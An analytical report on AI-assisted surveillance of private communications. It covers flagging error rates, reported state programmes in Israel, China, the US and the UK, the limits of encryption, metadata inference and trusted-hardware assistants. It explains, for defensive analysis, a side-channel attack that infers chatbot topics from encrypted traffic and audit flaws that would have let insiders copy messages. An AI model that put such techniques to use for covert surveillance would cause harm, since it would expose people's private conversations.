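Google's figures are for hash matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. This requires no judgement about meaning, so the low error rate is little guide to how well a machine reads conversations. Yubo's system looked for new images and for grooming, meaning adults' attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. That task is much closer to machine reading, and in 2024 the system's error rate was about 24 times Google's. Meta's figure is probably too low, because it counts every decision as correct unless a user successfully appealed it.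 The Commission warns that the companies' data are not comparable.

All these percentages are shares of flags, not false-alarm rates. If Yubo is right about 87% of its flags, that may be because grooming is fairly common on such an app, or because Yubo set a high threshold and missed many cases. The Commission describes this trade-off between wrong flags and missed cases, but the companies' error rates do not include missed cases.

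Police figures look much worse. Germany's federal criminal police received 205,728 reports in 2024 from the American clearing house to which the companies send their findings, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint statement by the police, the interior ministry and the commissioner for child abuse. Only 106,353 of them (52%) concerned something criminal under German law. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, found that about half were still not criminally relevant in June 2026. (The reports kept coming after the exemption lapsed because several large companies continued to scan on other legal grounds.)

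A report can correctly identify material that breaks a company's rules or American law but not German law, so it would be wrong to say that the software fails half the time. It would be just as misleading to quote Meta's 0.12% as the chance that a report wastes police time or exposes an innocent person's private pictures. A legislator who hears either number should ask what counted as an error.

### Whether a second model removes the false alarms

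A stronger model could check every flag to reduce the base-rate problem. The cost estimate assumed such a check, and that it would dismiss 99% of the people flagged. How well the check works depends on how many of the first model's mistakes the stronger model repeats. The table starts with the 495 plotters and 50,000 innocent people the first model flagged, and assumes that the stronger model keeps 99% of the plotters.

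| First model's false alarms that the second repeats | Innocent people still flagged | Plotters still flagged | Share of flags right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 490 | 50% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 490 | 9% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 490 | 2% |
| 96% | 48,000 | 490 | 1% |

The 96% comes from Rao and Callison-Burch, who tested almost this arrangement on grading tasks. They gave three language models the cases where Jev was most confident but wrong. The language model gave the same wrong answer in 96% of them, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model. More expensive models from the same companies did not solve the problem. The table's last row is a pessimistic case for surveillance because it applies the 96% rate to every false alarm, while Rao and Callison-Burch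 measured it only on the most confident errors.

Other studies find that models tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies made them. Hossain and colleagues found that their three leading models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to about two independent models and did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

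A second model helps when it has something the first one lacked. In Lermen and colleagues' bulk experiment, semantic search alone found 4.4% of people at 99% precision, and adding models that compared the candidates raised this to 45%. The search measured only rough similarity, while the models could check whether the details fitted. Similarly, a stronger model that reads a month of someone's messages will identify the "bomb" as a reference to a film.

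Differences between the models can help too. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small, much less accurate ones that anyone can download. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) found a 52% overlap in findings between repeated reviews by one model, and a 37% to 46% overlap between reviews by different models.

A second reading by a stronger model will not help much when the messages themselves are misleading. A novelist researching a bombing, or teenagers who keep up a violent joke for weeks, may look just as suspicious even with more context. Staffing costs depend on how common such people are. If the stronger model dismissed only half of the 500,000 people flagged each day in the cost estimate, officers would have 250,000 cases a day instead of 5,000. Reviewing them would take about 36,000 officers and cost $12.5 million a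 day.

### Predictions that nobody can check

An agency can check a transcript against the recording, and can estimate how well a system finds critics by having people read a sample of messages. It cannot check a prediction of violence in the same way. Suppose a model flags a man as a likely attacker, the police visit him and no attack follows. Either the model was wrong or the visit stopped him. Just Security points out that misses are just as hard to interpret, since an attack by someone the model did not flag may have been impossible to foresee. No agency could therefore establish, for future attackers, the 99% detection rate used in the plotter example.

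An agency could partly check the model by running it on the old messages of people who later carried out attacks, but there are few such people, and the model may have learned about the famous cases from news reports in its training data. A proper experiment would leave a random half of the flagged people alone and count the attacks, but no government would accept this.

This makes the judgement of the officer who reviews a flag more important. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own reading of the evidence, can distort that judgement. Just Security warns that analysts may trust language models too much because the output sounds confident and well reasoned even when the evidence is weak. It also notes that a model can give materially different answers to the same question, which an officer who sees only one answer would not discover.

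If officers correctly cleared 90% of the 50,000 innocent people in the plotter example, 5,000 would remain under suspicion, compared with 25,000 if persuasive summaries led officers to clear only half. Officers might also dismiss a real plotter after a hundred false alarms in a row. An agency can measure both kinds of error by slipping cases with known answers into the officers' queues and counting how many they get wrong.

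## Establishing what governments already do with AI and communications

The best-documented use of AI on a whole population's private communications is Israel's surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. The Israeli army recorded millions of phone calls, rated text messages for danger and used language models to find people to arrest. Israel could record the calls because it controls the phone networks, and ordinary mobile calls have no end-to-end encryption. The evidence from China and the United States mostly concerns public posts and purchased records. Outsiders know very little about what data British agencies analyze with their models.

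Intelligence agencies work in secret, so the reliability of a claim about them depends largely on how it became public. Leaked internal documents and court testimony are the strongest evidence, because officials wrote the documents for their own use or gave the testimony under oath. Reporting that several insiders confirm comes next, though each may have seen only part of a programme. Official statements are convincing when they admit something awkward, but much less so when they deny it. Procurement records are the weakest, since an agency may buy a tool and never use it.

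### Israel's archive of Palestinian phone calls

Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, has long intercepted Palestinians' calls. An ordinary mobile call is encrypted at most between the phone and the mast, so whoever controls the network can record it. Until 2022, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects on its own servers. It then moved from targeted to bulk interception when it began using a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where it could store the calls of millions.

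This account comes from a joint investigation published in August 2025 as The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* and +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and obtained internal Microsoft documents. The Guardian's title was a slogan inside the unit. A million calls an hour would be about five a day for each of the roughly five million Palestinians in the two territories, which is probably close to all their calls.

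According to the leaked files, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025. The Guardian could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. The newspaper equates the total to about 200 million hours of audio, which assumes fairly high sound quality. With the stronger compression assumed in the cost estimate, the same space would hold a year's calls for the example country of 50 million people. One insider told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been significantly cheaper than renting Microsoft's, so a state can evidently afford storage on this scale.

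Officers could replay a call long after it took place. One source said that before an airstrike on someone in a crowded area, officers would use the archive to examine calls by people nearby. Three Unit 8200 sources said that the archive had helped the army prepare deadly strikes. Others said it was used for blackmail and to find reasons to detain people the army already wanted to arrest. Several insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by catching people who planned attacks. Documents support the account of how calls were stored, but the claims of harm and benefit rest on anonymous insiders.

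### From recordings to arrests

Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, began expanding the surveillance after a wave of stabbings and car attacks in 2015. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services. A system from this period, called "noisy message", scans all text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and gives each a risk rating based on suspicious words. It can identify people who mention weapons or say they want to die. Sariel wrote in a 2021 book that some attackers do not know even a day beforehand that they will act. If so, no system could find their plans in messages sent before then. At most, it could flag people in a similar mood.

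The unit has since added language models. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (March 2025) describes models that transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and sort the results. Two sources said the army uses them to find people who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Another said the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during raids.

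Translation may have mattered most. Commanders in the West Bank used to depend on the unit's language centres, much as FBI agents depended on their linguists. Now they can read the intercepted material in Hebrew without knowing Arabic, and they choose whom to arrest from growing lists. One source said a division commander sometimes simply wants 100 arrests a month.

Several sources told +972 Magazine that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, a renewable six-month prison term imposed on secret evidence, without charge or trial. They also said the models had significantly increased the number of arrests. They gave no figures, and the war that began in October 2023 would probably have raised the number anyway. They considered the scale of the arrests a more pressing problem than the models' accuracy. The army replied only that it uses such tools in a rigorous process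 led by professionals.

Unit 8200 was also training a large model of its own. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who introduced himself as the project's leader, described it at a public conference in Tel Aviv in 2024, and three security sources confirmed that it existed. Commercial models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, which people rarely write online, so the unit trained its model on intercepted communications. One source put the training text at 100 billion words, as much as the example country writes in four and a half days. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had used it.

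This project gives an agency a new reason to record people it doesn't suspect of anything. A call in which someone says they are waiting outside a school has no intelligence value, but a source described such calls as "gold" for training.

Lavender, a separate Israeli program that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, provides the clearest evidence of how carefully officers check a machine's suggestions. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) summarizes the reporting on it. The inputs reportedly included family connections and intercepted calls. At one point Lavender had flagged up to 37,000 people, and one source said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. +972 Magazine reports that the army bombed many of the people Lavender flagged,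 usually at home with their families, and knew that the program was wrong 10% of the time. At that rate, up to 3,700 people would have been flagged by mistake. The Israeli military says that such systems assist analysts and don't replace human decisions.

### What Microsoft confirmed

In May 2025, Microsoft acknowledged that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation, but said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). An Associated Press investigation, cited by Fortune, had found that the Israeli army used Microsoft's Azure to transcribe, translate and process material from mass surveillance, and could then compare the results with its own targeting systems. It also found that the military's use of commercial AI products had grown almost 200-fold after the Hamas-led attack of October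 7, 2023.

When the story about the phone calls appeared in August, Microsoft said that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli army denied that it was working with Microsoft on storing or processing data. Seven weeks later Smith (2025), the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting. The evidence included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled services to one unit, which Smith did not name. The admission is hard to reconcile with the army's denial, and it is more credible because it embarrassed both Microsoft and a customer.

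The main allegation is still partly open. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, from June 2026, explains that the company and its outside lawyers examined only Microsoft's own business records, not the ministry's data, on the principle that a customer's content is private. Those records showed that the ministry had rented storage and AI services, but not whether the files were phone calls. The evidence for that still comes from the leaked documents and the insiders.

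Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, add that senior people at Microsoft worried that some employees in Israel had not been open with headquarters about what they knew. The head of the Israeli business left. Microsoft promised closer checks before signing national security contracts and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously.

Unit 8200 probably kept its recordings after losing Microsoft's services, since a state that already has the plaintext can take it to another supplier. According to The Decoder, sources told the reporters that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud, and the data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after the story came out. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army, according to SecurityWeek.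 Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the army from using one of the army's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions for the same purpose.

### Public posts and purchased records

Most of the evidence on China comes from research and from companies that caught users asking for help. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives government funding, reported that China was developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor what minorities say online. As in Israel, the aim was to cover languages that commercial models handle poorly. Such research is good evidence of what officials want, but it doesn't show how widely the police use the results.

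In a February 2025 report on misuse, OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring social media. OpenAI could not confirm the users' claim that the tool sent Chinese authorities reports about protests in Western countries, and the users had reason to exaggerate because they were promoting it. That October, OpenAI described a user who wanted help with a proposal to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and others with police records. The proposed system may never have been built. Neither case involved breaking encryption. The monitoring tool read posts on public platforms, and the proposed system would have used records that transport companies and the police already held.

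In the United States, the State Department reportedly used AI in 2025 to review foreign students' social media accounts. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* notes that the programme, known as "Catch and Revoke", was meant to find people who appeared to support Hamas and cancel their visas. Several students lost their visas that spring, but it is uncertain how many of them AI had identified. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, a lawsuit over the arrests of student protesters, a Homeland Security official testified that analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, a private website that names people it accuses of hatred of Israel or Jews.

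American agencies also buy data. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence confirmed this in a report declassified in 2023 and recommended that the agencies catalogue what they buy. Ball describes how an agency could legally match such data to an anonymous social media account. Someone who once used the account to log in to a delivery service may have linked it to their name and home address. The experiments by Lermen and colleagues suggest that a model could make many such matches cheaply.

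Ball's article opens with an imagined crackdown on protesters, in which federal agencies combine purchased data, AI-run fake accounts and face recognition. Nothing like the whole scenario has happened. Ball talked to current and former police staff, former intelligence agents and people at AI companies, and argues that every component already exists and is widely used. Those conversations are reasonable evidence of what agencies could do, but they don't show that any agency has combined the components and used them on a whole movement.

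### What outsiders can learn about British agencies

Privacy International, a British campaign group, published an investigation of AI in the UK's intelligence agencies in November 2026. The group had to rely on leaks, vaguely worded procurement notices and public statements, and concluded that the agencies "appear to be" using AI to make sense of large quantities of public and private data. Its longer report, published the same day, lists translation, summarising, sentiment analysis and profiling as likely uses.

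The firmest evidence in the investigation comes from the heads of the CIA and of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who wrote in 2024 that their agencies used AI for tasks from summarising to finding key information "in a sea of data". Other items are more ambiguous. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would host data for British intelligence agencies, but such a contract doesn't specify which data a model will read. In July 2025 the British government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund another £330 million over four years for technology with civilian and security uses, which may include AI.

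In 2023, UK intelligence agencies asked for weaker safeguards on bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of records mostly about people of no interest to them. Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws* reported that they wanted to use the records to train AI models. This suggests they had plans to do so, since agencies rarely press for permission they don't intend to use. But the request concerned these datasets, not intercepted messages.

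Privacy International showed that British agencies use AI and want more data for it. Its evidence does not establish whether AI models read Britons' private messages, how often they are wrong or whether their mistakes have harmed anyone. The group suspects that agencies in most other countries face just as few restrictions, which is plausible, but it studied mainly the UK.

### How much of the material was already readable

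| Case | Data and its protection | What the software did | Who checked the output | What happened to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, calls and texts | Calls and texts from phone networks; not end-to-end encrypted | Transcribed, translated, rated and searched | Officers and commanders, some with no Arabic | Arrests, detention and airstrikes, according to insiders |
| China, monitoring of social media | Public posts | Collected and analysed posts, according to the tool's promoters | Unknown | Unknown |
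| China, proposed check on Uyghurs' travel | Bookings and police records; readable by their holders | Would have compared the two | Not applicable | None known; only a proposal |
| US, student visas | Public posts | Reportedly flagged apparent Hamas supporters | Government staff, to an unknown extent | Some students lost visas; AI's part uncertain |
| US, purchased data | Records that companies sell | Could link anonymous accounts to names | Unknown | Unknown |
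| UK agencies | Unknown mix of public and private data | Summarised and searched; probably translated and profiled | Unknown | Unknown |

Wherever the source of the data is known, the state could get it in readable form from a network, a public website or a company. None of the reporting describes an agency breaking end-to-end encryption to feed a model. One Israeli source mentioned WhatsApp chats, which are end-to-end encrypted, but only as an example of text that is hard to find online.

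There are at least two explanations for this pattern. Encryption may be working, so that agencies apply AI to whatever it leaves exposed. In that case, giving them access to encrypted messages would greatly extend what they can analyze with AI. Or agencies may already get most of what they want from calls, posts and purchased records, and encrypted messages would add little. The Israeli case gives some support to both explanations. Unit 8200 gained great power over people from ordinary calls and texts, but it also went to considerable trouble to obtain the content of everyone's calls when it already had the content of suspects' calls.

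The pattern may also be partly a result of uneven reporting. Agencies guard their methods of breaking into phones more closely than almost anything else, so reporters are less likely to hear about a model that reads messages from hacked devices. Work on public posts and cloud contracts involves thousands of people outside the agencies, and some of them talk to reporters.

### Whether agencies can use what they collect

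Sceptics can reasonably object that an agency may store far more communications than it can analyse. After the Snowden leaks, as Ball puts it, the NSA seemed to be drowning itself in data. Israel's experience also offers some support for the objection. Sayedoff recalled that when ChatGPT appeared, officers imagined software agents that would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. The team made little progress at first. Unit 8200 had also been storing calls in the cloud for more than a year when Hamas attacked in October 2023, although the attack was not a fair test of the archive, which initially focused on the West Bank.

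Ball thinks AI has ended this reprieve, and the cost estimate supports that view. At 10 cents an hour, transcribing 200 million hours of calls would cost $20 million. The objection also assumes that an archive is useful only if someone reads most of it. An officer who has already chosen a person to arrest needs only that person's calls, so a state can hold power over everyone while its staff listen to very few recordings. One officer told +972 Magazine that "almost no one" in the territories is still clean in terms of what intelligence has on them.

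Better records could settle much of the disagreement. The FBI's auditors counted the hours of audio collected and the hours reviewed. An inspector today would also need to know how many hours a machine had transcribed and how many of the transcripts a model had rated. For a sample of arrests, the inspector could check whether each case began with a model's flag or officers searched the archive after choosing the suspect. If most cases began with a flag, the police would be using the machines to find people they would otherwise have missed.

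The inspector could also compare districts that received the tools at different times, because a general rise in arrests during a war would affect them all. To learn how much difference encryption makes, the inspector could compare how many people the models flagged before and after those people switched from ordinary calls to encrypted apps. A large drop would mean encryption was limiting the system. If the rate stayed the same, the agency was getting what it needed from another source.

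## Listing what encryption protects and what it leaves readable

End-to-end encryption protects the content of chats in a few very large messaging apps. It doesn't cover most email, ordinary phone calls, workplace chats, private messages on many social networks or conversations with most AI chatbots. Even in apps that have it, an AI assistant on someone's phone may read the decrypted messages and send them to a server. So how much encryption limits a state depends on which channels people use and how they use them.

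### Auditing one person's communications

1. List every channel the person used in the past month, including work accounts and chatbots.
2. For each channel, find out whether only the participants' devices hold the keys. Digital Tattoo's *Texting Apps*, a University of British Columbia guide, lists which popular apps support end-to-end encryption, but an app can support it and leave it off by default, so check the setting too.
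3. Look for other copies of the messages, such as backups, linked computers and stored notifications.
4. Find out whether an AI feature on any participant's phone reads the chat, and where it processes the text.
5. Note what metadata the provider keeps.
6. Estimate the share of messages on each channel, and mark the channels that carry the most sensitive ones.

The table shows what each provider is technically able to hand over, whether or not the law allows it. It assumes that the encryption itself holds. (Researchers reported weaknesses in some algorithms in December 2026, but better ones already exist, according to Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*.)

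| Channel | Who can decrypt the content | What an order to the provider yields |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messengers, such as Signal and WhatsApp | The participants' devices | Account details and some metadata |
| Ordinary email | The email company | Stored messages, attachments and metadata |
| Ordinary text messages (SMS) | The phone companies | Metadata, plus content that the company keeps or intercepts |
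| Ordinary phone calls | The phone companies | Call records, plus audio from the time a wiretap starts |
| Workplace tools | Usually the provider, and often the employer | Messages, files and activity logs |
| Cloud backups | The storage company, unless the backup has end-to-end encryption | Possibly years of messages from an encrypted app |
| Private messages on social media | Usually the platform | Text, pictures, voice notes and contacts |
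| AI chatbots | Usually the chatbot company | Questions, answers and uploaded files |

Suppose an organiser in the example country sends 25 messages a day on WhatsApp, six by email, five in a workplace app and four on Instagram. End-to-end encryption covers 25 of the 40, or 62.5%. If everyone had similar habits, providers could still hand over 750 million readable messages a day, which the small model could read for about $1,100. The share is an imperfect measure of protection, because an organiser who plans a strike on WhatsApp can still reveal it by emailing a printer about the banners.

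Staff don't always use their workplace's official tools, so an audit of an employer's Microsoft Teams account alone would miss much of their sensitive conversation. In a survey of 700 security leaders by BlackBerry, which sells secure communications software, 83% named WhatsApp as a common channel for such conversations, 54% named personal email and 50% named Teams, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

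Backups can expose more than any single conversation. Google encrypts Android backups by default, and Signal keeps its messages out of iPhone backups, but WhatsApp users have to turn on encrypted backup themselves (Feisty Duck, *Messaging Encryption Has Come a Long Way but Falls Short*, February 2026). Turning it on protects little if the people they message leave theirs off.

Notifications create copies of messages too. Techlore, a privacy education site, says phones can store message previews in a local database, where someone who has the phone may recover them. It says Apple has since issued an update to fix this on iPhones. Notification content can also pass through Apple's and Google's servers, which a government can order the companies to search.

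### How much messaging is end-to-end encrypted

A reliable current estimate of the share of communications that are end-to-end encrypted is hard to find. *Scoping Law Enforcement's Encrypted Messaging Problem*, from the American think tank CSIS, estimated that end-to-end encryption covered about 18% of all communications traffic, based on figures for 2016. People sent about 296 billion messages a day that year. WhatsApp alone now carries more than 100 billion a day, about a third of the 2016 total, but the total has probably grown as well.

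Even the WhatsApp figure of 100 billion messages a day dates from a 2020 earnings call, according to *39 Top WhatsApp Statistics For 2026*. The number of monthly users has since grown to 3 billion, according to *WhatsApp Key Statistics at a Glance (2026)*, a vendor's compilation. That works out to 50 messages per user per day with 2 billion users, or 33 with 3 billion, so the example country's 40 is realistic.

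The share must also differ greatly between countries. The Outlier (2024), a South African data journalism site, counted 1.34 billion users of WeChat, the main Chinese messaging app, and 900 million of Telegram. WeChat has no end-to-end encryption, and Telegram offers it only in "secret chats". A legislator should therefore use national figures on app use, since a global average is a poor guide to any one country.

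Instagram introduced end-to-end encryption as an option in 2023 and removed it on May 8, 2026. Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* reports that Meta, Instagram's owner, can now read the text, pictures, videos and voice notes in private messages. Digital Rights Foundation's *Instagram removes end-to-end encryption* notes that Meta can also use this content for moderation, safety checks and legal requests.

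Meta explained that very few people had turned the option on. Sifaoui (2026) replied in *Built to fail* that low use was predictable because Meta had offered the option only in some regions and never as the default. Encryption advocates warned in a statement published by the Internet Society that the change would expose millions of users to harm. But if few people used the option, most Instagram messages were already readable before May, and the larger loss is probably the prospect of encryption by default. Gioino (2026) reports in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* that TikTok will not use end-to-end encryption for its messages either.

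Other companies went the opposite way. In May, Apple and Google began to roll out end-to-end encryption for RCS, the newer standard for text messages, between iPhones and Android phones. *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats* (Klosowski, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, welcomed the change. According to the Global Encryption Coalition, about 4 billion people use these phones and could benefit once the rollout is complete. Until then, an auditor should check whether each conversation is encrypted, because phones can fall back to ordinary texts. The coalition also reports that Discord, a chat service with over 150 million users, made end-to-end encryption the default for voice and video calls that month, though the announcement did not cover text chats.

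### What metadata reveals

Metadata can identify a protest's organisers even when their messages can't be read. If 40 people each contact a different neighbourhood group within minutes of hearing from one person, that person is probably coordinating something. A call to a cancer clinic followed by several calls to close relatives suggests a diagnosis. Locations and times can show who met whom, and the choice of app can hint at a person's politics if most of its users belong to one political movement.

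Even the strict mathematical definition of end-to-end encryption leaves some metadata exposed. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) explains that an outsider must be unable to learn anything about a message's content, such as its first letter or whether it contains a given word. But the definition assumes that the outsider knows the message's length.

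Ordinary software could map contacts long before language models existed, and it is still cheaper for the first stage. A written record of one message's sender, recipient, time, size and location might take 30 tokens, twice as many as the average message in the example country. Having the small model read all 2 billion records would cost $6,000 a day. It makes more sense to have ordinary software find unusual patterns and a language model examine only those.

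The model can then compare a timeline of someone's contacts with their public posts and a list of which phone numbers belong to clinics or campaign offices. It can suggest an explanation for the pattern of contacts and write it up for an officer who has never used a database. But the evidence may fit several explanations. For example, a journalist who covers a protest may contact the same people as its organiser.

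Providers differ in how much metadata they keep. Signal has answered American subpoenas with little more than the dates an account was created and last connected, while a phone company normally keeps a record of every call for billing. Switching to encrypted messages can therefore protect dissidents less than they expect, because an order to their phone company may reveal their contacts even if an order to Signal reveals almost nothing.

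### Inferring chatbot topics from encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper can sometimes work out what people ask a chatbot from the size and timing of the encrypted data. Chatbots usually send their replies in small pieces as they write them. Encryption scrambles each piece but barely changes its length, so an eavesdropper can record the sequence of sizes and pauses. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained software to recognise a topic from such sequences.

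The researchers tested 28 commercial models. They asked each one whether money laundering is legal, using 100 different wordings 100 times each, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the encrypted replies and trained three kinds of classifier to tell the replies about money laundering from the rest. They kept 20 of the 100 wordings for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise the topic from wordings that were not in their training data.

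For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored over 98% on a measure that combines precision and detection rate, where 100% is perfect. Google's Gemini models scored 82% to 84% and Amazon's Nova models 71% to 78%, perhaps because they send more tokens together. McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. They reported that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms.

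The experiment was too small to establish that last result. Even if the test had included all 11,716 background questions and produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 3,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate, only 2% to 7% of flags might be right in a search for a topic that appears in one conversation in 10,000. The test also covered only one topic, and an eavesdropper would have to choose each new topic and train a classifier for it. But performance improved with more training data, and a state could collect far more than the two researchers did.

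McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences that a provider can use: adding random padding to each piece, sending several tokens at once, and injecting dummy data. Each made the attack less effective but none stopped it, and padding and dummy data use more bandwidth. Some providers adopted initial fixes after the researchers warned them.

The attack matters most when a state controls the network but has no power over the chatbot company, for example when someone in an authoritarian country uses an American service. A state that can obtain the company's logs doesn't need to guess the topic.

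### Assistants that read decrypted messages

An AI assistant that summarises a chat or suggests a reply needs the messages as plaintext. It can read them once the phone has decrypted them, without breaking the encryption between phones. *How much data does your favorite messaging app collect?* (Millman, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of the messaging apps examined had AI features. Google's and Apple's operating systems also include assistants that can analyse whatever is on the screen.

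Knodel and colleagues prefer to run the assistant on the phone itself, because the messages then stay on a device that already had them. But powerful models need more memory and computing capacity than most phones have, especially cheap ones. If the phone sends the text to an ordinary server instead, the server's operator can read it, keep it and hand it over. Sending only a summary doesn't solve the problem, since end-to-end encryption is supposed to hide everything about the content.

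Trusted hardware is a compromise between the two. A model processes messages in an isolated section of a server's chips, called a trusted execution environment, where the server's owner cannot read them. Knodel and colleagues would accept this only if no third party could see or use the messages without breaking encryption, and if the system used them solely to fulfil the user's request. A fourth option, computing on data while it stays encrypted, would remove the need to trust the hardware, but de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, in *AI Assistants*, consider it impractical for now.

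Knodel and colleagues also rule out using encrypted chats to train a model that other people will use. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, in Tech Policy Press, explains that the model might memorise a message, which a stranger could then extract by asking the right question. They recommend that assistants in encrypted apps stay off until users turn them on, and that companies stop claiming end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses the content by default.

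In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, the cryptographer Matthew Green asks who the assistant works for, a question that none of these designs can settle. An assistant that can answer its owner's questions about everything on a phone could also answer the government's. An agency might ask whether the owner had written hate speech or cheated on taxes, and receive only a yes or no. Running the model on the phone would not prevent this, and the agency would not have to pay for the reading, because the owner's phone would do it.

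A government would still need the power to compel the company to give it access to the assistant, as it would for mandatory scanning on devices. Green argues that the assistant removes the technical obstacle, because companies will already have built and installed the difficult part. Who controls the assistant therefore matters as much as where it runs.

Some app makers have tried to keep AI assistants out of chats. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called AI agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging in 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*). A year later, Signal updated its phone apps to stop agents from reading chats and turned the protection on by default (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*). The EFF wants Apple and Google to go further and require a user's explicit consent before any system-level AI can read encrypted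 conversations.

### Whether trusted hardware is secure enough

WhatsApp's version of trusted hardware, Private Processing, is the best-documented case. It works roughly as follows:

1. The phone asks the server to prove which software it is running.
2. The chip returns a signed fingerprint of that software, which the phone checks against approved versions.
3. The phone encrypts the messages so that only the locked section of the server can open them.
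4. The model processes them there and returns an encrypted answer.

The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how the server loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used those settings to insert a program that copied every message, and the phone would still have accepted the fingerprint. Because of another flaw, an attacker who broke into a server just once could have reused its proof of identity indefinitely on a fake server.

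Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work but requires rigorous attention to detail. These results are encouraging for this system, but other companies are likely to repeat the same mistakes and may not pay for such a thorough review.

*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, September 2026) makes the EFF's case against relying on these systems. It argues that trusted hardware on a company's servers doesn't resolve the conflict between AI and secure messaging, though it treats AI that runs entirely on the phone as less worrying. End-to-end encryption gives a mathematical guarantee that the company can't read the messages. With trusted hardware, users must instead rely on the chip, the software and the people who maintain them. Green likewise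 calls Apple's system "a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption", though much better than an ordinary server.

The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, adds that a government could coerce Meta into extracting a key from the hardware and reading the supposedly private requests. This is a serious objection because Meta, unlike an outside hacker, already has physical access to the machines, and Trail of Bits notes that the AMD chips don't fully protect against advanced physical attacks.

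The companies had already set out their defence. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promises that people can see when a feature uses the system and can keep their most sensitive chats out of it. Apple sends each request to a randomly chosen server, so an attacker who compromised a few servers could not easily pick out one person's messages. Supporters also point out that the provider has no readable log of queries. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a subpoena therefore can't compel the company to produce them.

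That works well against an order for last year's conversations, but less well against an order to change the system to copy future ones. Public records of approved software would make such a change easier to detect, if outsiders can check what the software does. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on this but had not fully achieved it. Trusted hardware is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise use an ordinary chatbot, but for a chat that would otherwise stay on the participants' phones, it adds a new place where a state could try to get the messages.

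### One participant can expose the whole chat

Each person in an encrypted chat has a readable copy of everything the others send. If one of them turns on an assistant that sends the conversation to an ordinary server, the company running that server can read the messages of people who never agreed to it. Encryption can't prevent this, because the assistant reads a copy its user received legitimately.

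The risk grows quickly with group size. If a share *p* of people use such an assistant on all their chats, and users are spread evenly through the population, the chance that a group of *n* people contains at least one user is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of people with such an assistant | Two people | Ten people | Fifty people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 19% | 65% | 99% |
| 30% | 51% | 97% | Almost 100% |

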